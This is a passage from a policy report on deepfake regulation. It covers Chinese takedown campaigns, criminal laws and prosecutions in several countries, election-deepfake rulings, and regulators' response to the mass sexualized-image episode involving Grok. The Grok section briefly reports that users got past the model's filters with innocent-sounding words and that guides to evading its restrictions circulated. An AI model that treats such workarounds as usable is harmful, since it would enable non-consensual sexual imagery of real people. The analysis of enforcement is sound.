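The regulator's control over new releases is probably a stronger threat to a large AI provider than any of these fines. The regulator registered 133 generative services in September and October 2026 alone, and a company that wants its next model registered has good reason to take a warning seriously. If so, large companies are under more pressure than the published penalties show, although outsiders can't easily measure it.

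### What the totals leave out

The totals can't simply be added together. Shanghai's office reported 820,000 deleted posts and about 2,700 agents taken down by mid-June 2025, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Less than two weeks later, the national regulator reported 960,000 items and 3,500 products. If the national figures include Shanghai's, the city accounted for 85% of the deleted items, and adding the two totals would count those items twice. The two phases of the 2026 campaign seem to have been counted separately, because the second total is lower than the first. But the OECD's May summary gives 98,000 accounts, almost four times the total for the whole first phase as of July, so those figures must cover different periods, platforms or offenses.

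While the AI campaign was under way, platforms in a separate campaign deleted 241,000 staged videos without proper labels, dealt with 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. An AI-made video of a fake rescue could plausibly be counted in both campaigns' figures. The broadcasting regulator also runs its own campaign. Its latest monthly figures, which 李 (2026) reports in *持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条*, show that platforms deleted about 300 videos for every account they punished.

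None of these figures comes with an estimate of the total number of violations. Deleting 543,000 unlabeled and misleading items would have removed about 90% of them if Chinese platforms carried 600,000 in February, but less than 1% if they carried 60 million. A rising total could mean more violations, better detection or more pressure on platforms to report large numbers. Platforms under such pressure are likely to delete some lawful content, but the campaign notices leave out posts that were deleted by mistake and later restored.

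The regulator calls the February examples "typical cases" (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*), but officials choose which cases to publish partly to educate the public. The published cases are useful for learning what the regulator wants to discourage, and much less useful for estimating how often it penalizes a large provider.

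A deleted item may also have harmed no one. The totals combine fraud and fake disaster footage with rewritten scenes from *Journey to the West*, a sixteenth-century novel. The 2026 campaign also covered what officials call "digital swill", which gov.cn, the government's website, describes as material with "muddled logic, harmful values, and distorted cultural narratives". Each deleted item counts once in the totals, regardless of how many people saw it or how much harm it did.

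State media present the labeling rules as a success. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-made video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, after which old friends called to borrow money. He thought nobody would have believed the video a month later, when it would have needed a label. This assumes that he would have added one or that the platform would have noticed it was missing. The following February, the regulator was still finding thousands of accounts posting unlabeled AI content. Researchers could test the rules better by adapting Indicator's audit of Western platforms. They could post AI-made items on Douyin and WeChat before and after an enforcement campaign and compare how many get a label.

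## How well do laws that punish users work?

A Chinese user who posts an unlawful AI picture mostly risks losing an account. In the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea, someone who makes or posts an intimate deepfake can go to prison, and EU countries must have similar offenses by June 2027. The laws differ in which act they punish.

### Posting, making and looking

American federal law applies only once someone publishes an image or threatens to. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* calls a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable person a "digital forgery". For publication, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly posted it online. If it shows an adult, they must also prove that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended or caused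 harm. If it shows a minor, they must instead prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that every state already had some law on intimate images, but many of those laws did not cover AI-made ones.

The Act covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic picture. A defendant could argue that the words "AI-generated" on a nudify tool's output take the picture outside the definition. The first conviction followed a guilty plea, so it did not test this argument.

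British law applies even before an image is shared. Under Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, it has been an offense since 6 February 2026 to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. A request is an offense even if nobody produces the image, as DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) explains. Prosecutors have six months to bring a case after they learn of sufficient evidence, but no more than three years after the offense, according to SCL's *This week’s Techlaw round-up*. That helps victims who discover an image long after someone made it. Sharing such an image was already a separate offense, with a maximum sentence of two years in the more serious cases.

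South Korea goes furthest in punishing users. Since late 2024, prosecutors there have not needed to prove that the maker of a sexual deepfake meant to distribute it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*. Buying, keeping or viewing one is also a crime. Anyone who uses sexual deepfakes for profit faces at least three years in prison, Daum's *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* reports.

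The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women sets a lower minimum. By 14 June 2027, member states must make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake and then release it to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalize threats to do so. The directive refers to images of someone "engaged in sexually explicit activities", so it is unclear whether it covers plain nudes, which are what nudify apps usually produce. Member states can adopt stricter laws.

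| | Act punished | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal)** | Publishing | 2 years; 3 if the victim is a minor |
| | Threatening to publish | 18 months; 30 if the victim is a minor |
| **United Kingdom** | Creating or requesting an image of an adult | 6 months |
| **South Korea** | Making or distributing | 7 years |
| | Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | 3 years |
| **EU directive** | Making and then publishing, or threatening to | Each country must set a maximum of at least 1 year |

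If the boy in the school example made the picture but showed it to nobody, he would not have violated the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In South Korea he would have committed a crime, and so might a friend who looked at the picture on the boy's phone. The new British offense would not apply because the girl is a minor, but older laws on indecent images of children would, and their penalties are much heavier.

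Laws against making or viewing harmful pictures cover more of the harm than laws against publishing them, but they are harder to enforce. A published picture is itself evidence, and other people can report it. A picture on someone's phone is usually discovered only if the police search the phone, the provider has kept records, or the maker shows it to someone.

### The first American cases

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the Act. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports. Most of that sentence must reflect other crimes. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's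 Office, Southern District of Ohio, 2026). He had threatened women with rape, sent one victim's colleagues a fake video of her having sex with her father, and put the faces of local boys into scenes of abuse.

Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that the indictment contained a single count under the new Act, for forgeries of adults. That count carries at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years come from offenses that existed before the Act. The defendant's campaign began in December 2024, and the Act's ban did not take effect until 19 May 2025, about a month before his federal arrest.

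Strahler was easy to identify because he knew his victims. He had posed as a sympathetic friend to one of them while sending her the messages. She went to the local police, and he confessed when they questioned him two days later. They arrested him, and he received an order to stay away from her. Three months later one of her colleagues began receiving the images, so neither the arrest nor the order stopped him for long.

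He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. A filter on any one of them would have made little difference, but a prosecution could cover everything he had made, whichever tool he had used. This is an advantage of punishing users, although he was prosecuted only after he had harmed at least six women and several children.

Two other cases concern people accused of publishing on a large scale. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2026) alleges that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures, and Beck reports that one album used graduation pictures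 from a high school yearbook. Shannon's content had millions of views. Beck reports that the FBI identified him by comparing his profile picture on the site with driver's license records.

Each man faces up to two years in prison. If a court convicted Shannon and imposed the maximum, he would serve about eight days for each woman. The penalty looks light for the most prolific publishers but is heavy for a student who posts one picture.

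Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 they seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey says in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (2026) that Italian police had reported the site and that American investigators shared their evidence with France. French police then arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. Seizing a site like this removes far more images than prosecuting one user, but the operators can move copies to a new address.

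There is less evidence from Britain, where the creation offense is ten months old and no official count of prosecutions seems to exist yet. Courts there have already imposed long sentences under older laws. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included using AI tools to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. As with Strahler, the sentence also covered other serious offenses, which in Nelson's case included encouraging the rape of children.

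### What South Korean police have recorded

South Korea has prosecuted far more people. Its police began a crackdown in August 2024, after the discovery of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew. The figures below cover only sexual deepfakes and come from OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*, Zum's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*, The Korea Herald and 김's *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (2026).

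| Period | Cases | Suspects | Share of suspects aged 10–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 180 | not given | not given |
| **January–July 2024** | 297 | 178 | 74% |
| **January–mid-October 2024** | 921 | 474 | 80% |
| **Late August 2024–March 2025** | not given | 963 | 69% |
| **November 2024–October 2025** | 1,553 | about 1,450 | 62% |
| **November 2025–October 2026** | 1,168 | not given | 59% |

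The periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. Police reported 1,176 cases for January to October 2026, slightly more than for the longer period in the last row. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives 649 cases by the end of November 2024, fewer than the 921 reports police had counted by mid-October that year.

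The high share of teenagers is much more consistent. It includes some 18- and 19-year-olds and also children under 14, who were about 15% of the suspects in 2024 and are too young for criminal punishment. The share of teenagers has fallen since then, perhaps because police have begun to pursue more adult buyers and sellers. In one recent case they arrested a man in his twenties who had offered on social media to turn photographs of people's acquaintances into sexual videos, along with 112 of his customers, all men. The identity and record-keeping duties on providers are meant to let police find users through their supplier, as they did in this case.

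### How many offenders are never caught?

South Korean police solved 3,267 of the 4,411 online sex crimes of all kinds recorded in the year to October 2026, or 74%. That rate is far above the 1% chance of being caught in the economics example, but it covers only offenses that reach the police, and many victims never find out that an image exists. If victims reported one image in 20, the chance of being caught for any one image would be less than 4%.

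There is no reliable count of how many intimate deepfakes people make. The closest Korean figure is the number of sexual deepfake videos sent to the state media regulator for review. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives 17,378 for January to August 2026, or about 2,170 a month, while police recorded about 118 cases a month, roughly one for every 18 videos. This ratio does not show how many offenders escape, because one offender can make many videos and the regulator may receive several copies of the same one. It also leaves out every image that nobody reported.

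The gap appears much larger in the United States. The charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a March 2025 report, and 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of someone. About 34 million Americans are in that age group, so 2% would be nearly 700,000 people. Only about two dozen respondents gave that answer, so sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 450,000 to a million. By July 2026, Beck had found three defendants charged under the federal Act. State and juvenile courts handle most cases against teenagers, and nobody publishes a national total of those cases, but there would need to be tens of thousands of them to narrow the gap much.

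### Why offenders are hard to reach

Police need to connect an image to a person, and foreign companies often hold the information they need to do so. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to 58%, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). An official at the media regulator said overseas sites rarely comply with requests to remove images. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a site, but the images remain online elsewhere.

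International agreements help. The United States and France exchanged evidence about CFAKE under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. South Korea was invited to join the convention in 2023 and had not done so by August 2026. But no treaty helps much if a service keeps no records or operates from a country that refuses to cooperate.

Even when the police have a suspect, they may not know which tool made the image. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, says this is very hard to establish without the suspect's device or browser history. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, Koltai also says the tools have become cheap, with some images costing a dollar or less. An investigation can take weeks of a detective's time, even though making the image takes only a few minutes.

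South Korean police have responded with undercover operations, carrying out 879 in the latest crackdown and arresting 877 people for cybersex crimes of all kinds. These operations find offenders whom no victim has reported, but at about one arrest per operation, the police would need thousands more officers to catch most of the people who make such images.

Teenagers who target classmates are easier to identify than anonymous adults, but harder to punish. In July 2026 police in Gyeonggi province finished a case against eight boys at one middle school who had made or shared sexual deepfakes of ten girls. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reports that four of the boys went to prosecutors and the other four, who were under 14, to a juvenile court. Children under 14 can't be sentenced to prison, so the seven-year maximum doesn't apply to them.

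Many teenage suspects also tell the police they didn't know they were committing a serious offense. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, said that many appeared to treat the images as entertainment to share among friends. Longer sentences can't deter people who don't know about them, so lessons in school might do more. A warning inside the app would reach users as they decide whether to make an image, but only the provider can add one.

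### Does the threat of punishment deter?

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced the number of intimate deepfakes. The most encouraging figures come from South Korea, where police recorded 1,176 deepfake offenses in the first ten months of 2026, down from 1,603 in the same period a year earlier. Police attribute the decline partly to tougher penalties and partly to the wider government response. They also ran more than three times as many undercover operations as the year before, which should have increased recorded offenses, so the decline may be real.

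The regulator's figures show the opposite trend. In eight months of 2026 it received more videos than in all of 2025, and at that pace the year's total would be about 26,000, above the previous record of 23,109 in 2024. The two counts also moved in opposite directions in 2025, when the number of videos fell by about a third and police cases rose well above the 2024 level. Neither count seems to be a good measure of how many images people make. Police cases depend on victims coming forward and on how hard officers look, and the regulator's count depends on who searches for videos and how many copies they find.

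An earlier decline is just as hard to interpret. Shortly after the crackdown began, reports to the police fell from 17.57 a day in mid-September 2024 to 2.86 a day in late October, according to The Korea Times (2024). The crackdown probably scared off some offenders. But the news had also encouraged victims of older offenses to come forward, and reports would have fallen anyway once they had done so.

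Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger sought help from a state center in 2025, up from 111 in 2018. The total includes cases involving real images, such as secretly filmed ones, and more victims seek help as a service becomes better known, so the increase does not show that the deepfake law failed.

Some offenders continue even after the authorities have caught them. Strahler did, and police allege that a serving officer in Seoul did too. Edaily's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026) reports that prosecutors had once let him off without a trial in a similar case. He then joined the police and allegedly kept making sexual deepfakes of acquaintances until undercover officers caught him. Such cases can't show how many other people the law stopped, because someone who decides against making an image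 doesn't appear in the statistics.

Researchers could learn more by running annual anonymous surveys in countries with different laws, or by comparing the number of visits to nudify sites before and after a new offense takes effect. Until they do, the main case for these laws is that they allow the police to stop persistent offenders and give victims official recognition that someone has wronged them.

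### Removal within 48 hours

Prosecuting a user does not take an image off the internet, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to set up a removal process. The Congressional Research Service notes that they had until 19 May 2026 to do so. The requirement covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband services are exempt. A nudify app that only returns a picture to the person who requested it is probably not covered, because it is not a forum for users' content.

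The victim, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". This duty is narrower than the hash matching that Ofcom recommends in Britain. If a user crops the image and reposts it, the victim may have to submit a new request.

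A platform has a strong reason to remove whatever someone reports, because it risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation if it wrongly leaves an image up, while the Act protects it from lawsuits over mistaken removals made in good faith. The person who posted the image has no statutory right to challenge the removal. The removal duty also lacks the criminal offense's exception for matters of public concern, so a platform might have to delete a newsworthy picture even if publishing it was not a crime. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned before the Act passed that people would use it to suppress lawful content. For a sexual deepfake of a private person, a mistaken removal usually does little harm compared with days of further circulation, but the objection is more serious for political satire, journalism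 and consensual adult content.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Victims can use its website TakeItDown.ftc.gov to report platforms that ignored a valid request or offer no way to make one. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine for breaching the duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that supports the Act's aim, feared that platforms on good terms with the administration would feel free to ignore requests. Without figures on complaints and removal times, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

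### Election deepfakes and free speech

American lawmakers have much less freedom to punish political deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California then passed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who maliciously distributed materially deceptive content about a candidate in the months around an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

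Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social network X brought related challenges. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment protects even many false statements about politics, and Mendez found that California had restricted far more speech than necessary. AB 2839 allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen. Mendez also struck down AB 2655, because Section 230 prevents states from making platforms liable for users' posts in this way.

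The state argued that a convincing fake released shortly before an election can do damage that a later correction can't repair. Mendez preferred remedies that leave the speech in place, such as replies from candidates and the press, and existing defamation law. That answer is weaker for a faked recording released the night before a vote, when there is hardly time to reply. A narrower law might survive, such as one limited to false information about when and where to vote.

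Intimate deepfakes are easier to regulate than political ones because the main question is whether the person consented, not whether a message is true. Congress also excluded matters of public concern from its criminal offense. The supreme courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images, largely because the laws protect privacy. The body in a deepfake is invented and reveals no private fact, so courts would have to extend that reasoning to the harm of putting a real person's face into a sexual scene. They will probably do so for a picture of a classmate. A crude sexual caricature of a president would be a harder case, but the Act should exclude most of those because it covers only fakes that look authentic.

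## What happened when regulators confronted Grok's sexual deepfakes?

Police usually deal with intimate deepfakes one offender at a time, but around New Year 2026, people used Grok to make perhaps three million sexualized images in eleven days, many from ordinary photographs women had posted of themselves. Grok's maker, xAI, and the social network X belonged to the same parent company, so one corporate group both provided the model and distributed its images. Because authorities pursued users as well as the companies, the episode can be used to compare user liability with provider duties for the same product.

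### From an editing button to mass undressing

The most detailed account comes from an investigation under PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok. X Corp. offers a chatbot inside X. xAI runs a separate app and website, as well as the @Grok account on X, which replies when someone mentions it under a post. Pictures made in the chatbot or the app stay private unless the user shares them, but @Grok posts them in the public thread.

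Users had been able to edit images through @Grok since about April 2025, and a new model in July was better at keeping faces recognizable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Over the next few days, users began asking @Grok to undress women in their photographs, often with requests as simple as "put her in a bikini". Some asked it to add bruises or blood. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a woman in South Carolina who posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini.

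The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December and that X started its crisis protocol the same day.

### How many images were there?

Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. In a 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times as many as the five leading deepfake websites combined. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

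These figures are closer than they look. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would produce about 1.8 million in eleven days, which matches another press estimate. According to a lawsuit cited by the ABA Journal, Grok posted 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, and between 41% and 65% of them contained sexualized content. That is 1.8 to 2.9 million sexualized images, so the estimates probably differ mainly in what they count as sexualized.

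Many of these images may not have been illegal everywhere. A bikini picture generally falls outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires nudity or sexual conduct, and the researchers couldn't check who had consented. But the estimates leave out the private images made in the app and on the website, where *Wired* found far more graphic material. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it could not reliably count sexualized deepfakes there.

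The comparison with other websites also suggests that some blocked users would not go elsewhere. The five sites together produced only about 80 images an hour, so most people using Grok this way had probably not been using those sites. Much of the demand seems to have arisen because Grok was free and one click away from a stranger's photograph. This supports the prediction by Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues that friction would deter impulsive users, although nobody knows how many more images people were making privately with nudify apps.

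### X's first answer was to punish users

In early January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. It suspended accounts and reported some users to the police. Both companies later told the Canadian regulator that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", because the user supplies the prompt and decides what to make.

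The companies have a reasonable case. xAI's rules already prohibited sexualizing children and depicting real people pornographically. The company says it filtered prompts and outputs and compared images with databases of known child abuse material. Both companies say "adversarial users" evaded these safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", and no filter stops every determined user. The companies deny they ever intended Grok to make such pictures.

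However, asking Grok for a bikini image takes no special skill. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of people might make them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

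The police could not keep up with the number of images Grok produced. Irish police had 200 investigations open by 14 January and 244 by 3 March, about half of them concerning child abuse material. Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour worldwide, or about 244 every two minutes. Britain's offense of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake took effect too late to cover the images made in January.

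xAI has also used the courts against a user. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that it did so in July over child abuse material, while facing lawsuits of its own on the same subject.

### The paywall and the restrictions of 14 January

News outlets reported on 9 January that only paying subscribers could still get images from @Grok, though the companies date the change to 8 January. A paywall reduces the number of users and links those who remain to a payment method, so it works as a rough form of identity verification. But anyone could still make the same pictures for free with the "Edit Image" button or in the app.

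A second change on 8 January received less attention. The companies told the Canadian regulator that xAI had begun blocking requests to @Grok that would produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January xAI extended this block to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website, including for paying subscribers. *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* reports that X also announced location-based blocks on pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal.

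The nonprofit group AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in more than half of about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. The share had fallen to close to 10% in its sample from 13 and 14 January.

Grok kept producing sexual deepfakes, and CBS News could still get them in late January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok sometimes sexualized pictures even when told that the people in them had not consented. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website. Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

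X Corp. told the Canadian regulator in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The regulator replied that it did not know the original total. If that total was the peak implied by the Center's estimate, about 270,000 images a day, half would still be about 135,000 a day. xAI gave no figures for its app and website. It later further limited image generation for non-paying users and improved its detection of requests to remove clothing.

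### Blocks lasted days, investigations many months

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines restored access after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia did so after 12 days, citing new safeguards, and Indonesia after 22. A block takes effect quickly but also cuts off lawful users, which gives a government a reason to accept assurances before anyone has tested them.

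In Britain, Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok from accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

The News International described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied. A decision may still take some time. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in mid-October officials were still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which X would have a right to answer. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

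Ofcom's investigation has already led to one definite change. Its staff found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and the company fixed this immediately. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act to determine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into the network, and whether it had sent officials the required risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk. One of them classifies the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

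The British and Irish data protection authorities began investigations in February. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began its investigation in January and finished on 11 June. It found that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information to make sexualized deepfakes without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. It recommended suspending Grok's image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The Office could not compel them, and in its news release it called for powers to issue orders and fines.

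French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. On 9 January, Japan's government asked X's local subsidiary for improvements, and a week later it had received no reply. Japan's AI law has no penalties for ignoring such a request.

### Lawsuits in the United States and Britain

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. The woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee and the city of Baltimore sued in March, and Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, sued in June. The plaintiff in a newer California case alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

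Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed a complaint against xAI and X Corp. on 18 November. She alleges that Grok posted sexualized pictures of her, some with her hijab removed. She also alleges that X responded to her reports by hiding the images from her while other users could still see them. The companies have not yet answered these allegations in court.

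Much of the litigation so far has been about where the cases should be heard. In July, a federal judge in New York refused to delay moving one woman's case to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). But a judge in California refused to pause the class action or send it to Texas, according to *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Law360). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether xAI is liable.

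xAI has gone to court against regulation as well. In July it challenged Minnesota's law against nudification services on free-speech grounds. A federal judge has let the state enforce the law while the case continues, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports.

### What changed the product?

The companies introduced the first technical restrictions eleven days after starting the crisis protocol. During that time they deleted images and punished users, but Grok was still producing thousands of sexualized images an hour, according to the 24-hour count. The Center's estimate starts on 29 December, so it counts only images made after the companies say they knew about the problem.

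Within a week of the restrictions on 8 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen by about four fifths. Most of that drop must have come before the wider restrictions of 14 January. The drop is the episode's best evidence that changing the product worked better than threatening its users, but it is only a before-and-after comparison. Interest may have been fading anyway, some users may have moved to the app, and the total number of such images may have fallen more slowly than their share.

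It is harder to say what made the companies act. The table shows when each measure formally began and which changes it could have caused, judging by the dates.

| Measure | Began | Result by early December 2026 | Possible effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ofcom's request for an explanation** | 5 January | X replied by the deadline | Restrictions of 8 January |
| **National blocks** | 10–16 January | Lifted within 5–22 days | Restrictions of 14 January |
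| **Ofcom's investigation** | 12 January | No decision | Restrictions of 14 January; later, better age checks |
| **Canadian investigation** | 15 January | Violations found, no fine | Later safeguards, audits and reports |
| **Private lawsuits** | 15 January | No known ruling on liability | Later safeguards |
| **European Commission's investigation** | 26 January | No decision | Later safeguards |

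By 8 January, no country had blocked Grok and Ofcom had not opened a formal investigation, so neither action can have directly caused the first restrictions. But French ministers had already reported Grok to prosecutors, and Ofcom's deadline was a day away, so fear of regulatory action is a plausible cause, along with bad publicity. By 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. California's attorney general announced another that day. The dates are not enough to separate these influences.

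The lawsuits and the European investigation came too late to explain either set of restrictions, though they may have discouraged the companies from relaxing them. SpaceX, which has owned both companies since February, warned investors about the threat of liability before any court had ruled. Its stock-market filing put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

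### When the provider also owns the platform

Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content. A picture that @Grok posts in a thread is covered because other users can see it. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app and website. If those images were pornographic, the provider had to check users' ages, but the Act did not require it to prevent their creation.

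The "Edit Image" button on X crossed this boundary by opening Grok's own website, from which the user could then post the result on X. Ofcom therefore had authority over the spread of a picture but not its creation, although companies under common ownership handled both.

The companies' risk assessments also had gaps. xAI did not assess @Grok separately, arguing that the account only combined two existing functions, image generation and posting. The Canadian regulator replied that combining them created a different risk, because everyone in the thread could see the result. X Corp. had assessed an older image model and did not update that assessment until March 2026.

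In the EU, the question is whether X may leave Grok out of its risk reports. Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act requires X to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the European Commission agrees, large platforms could no longer treat built-in chatbots as someone else's product. The EU's new ban on undressing tools applies directly to xAI as a provider, but it does not apply to what happened in January.

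Common ownership also complicates the case against users. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who knowingly publish an image, but here xAI's account posted it, so a user could argue that he had only asked for the picture. The companies say the user initiates and determines what @Grok posts, but xAI also told the Canadian regulator that @Grok is in many ways like any other account on X, and the holder of an ordinary account is normally responsible for its posts.

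The Canadian regulator held both the provider and the distributor responsible, rather than choosing one party among them and the user. It reasoned that each company had used people's personal information commercially, through a tool the companies had built and offered to the public. The lawyer Samra takes this as a warning that AI developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse. Privacy law can thus apply to both companies, but in Canada it did not let the regulator order either of them to switch off the image generator.

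## When do courts hold the provider responsible, and when the user?

The lawsuits over Grok are still undecided, but courts in China, Germany and the United States have ruled on other disputes over model outputs. Their rulings vary even when the facts look alike. Two Chinese courts held AI platforms liable for pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, while a third cleared a platform and ordered its user to pay. Outcomes usually depended on who controlled the output, what the provider knew and intended, how it earned its money, and which precautions it took.

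| Case | Disputed output | Result for the provider | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guangzhou, Ultraman (2024)** | Pictures made from a text prompt | Liable, 10,000 yuan | Not sued |
| **Hangzhou, Ultraman (2024)** | Pictures from models that users had trained | Liable for helping, 30,000 yuan | Not sued |
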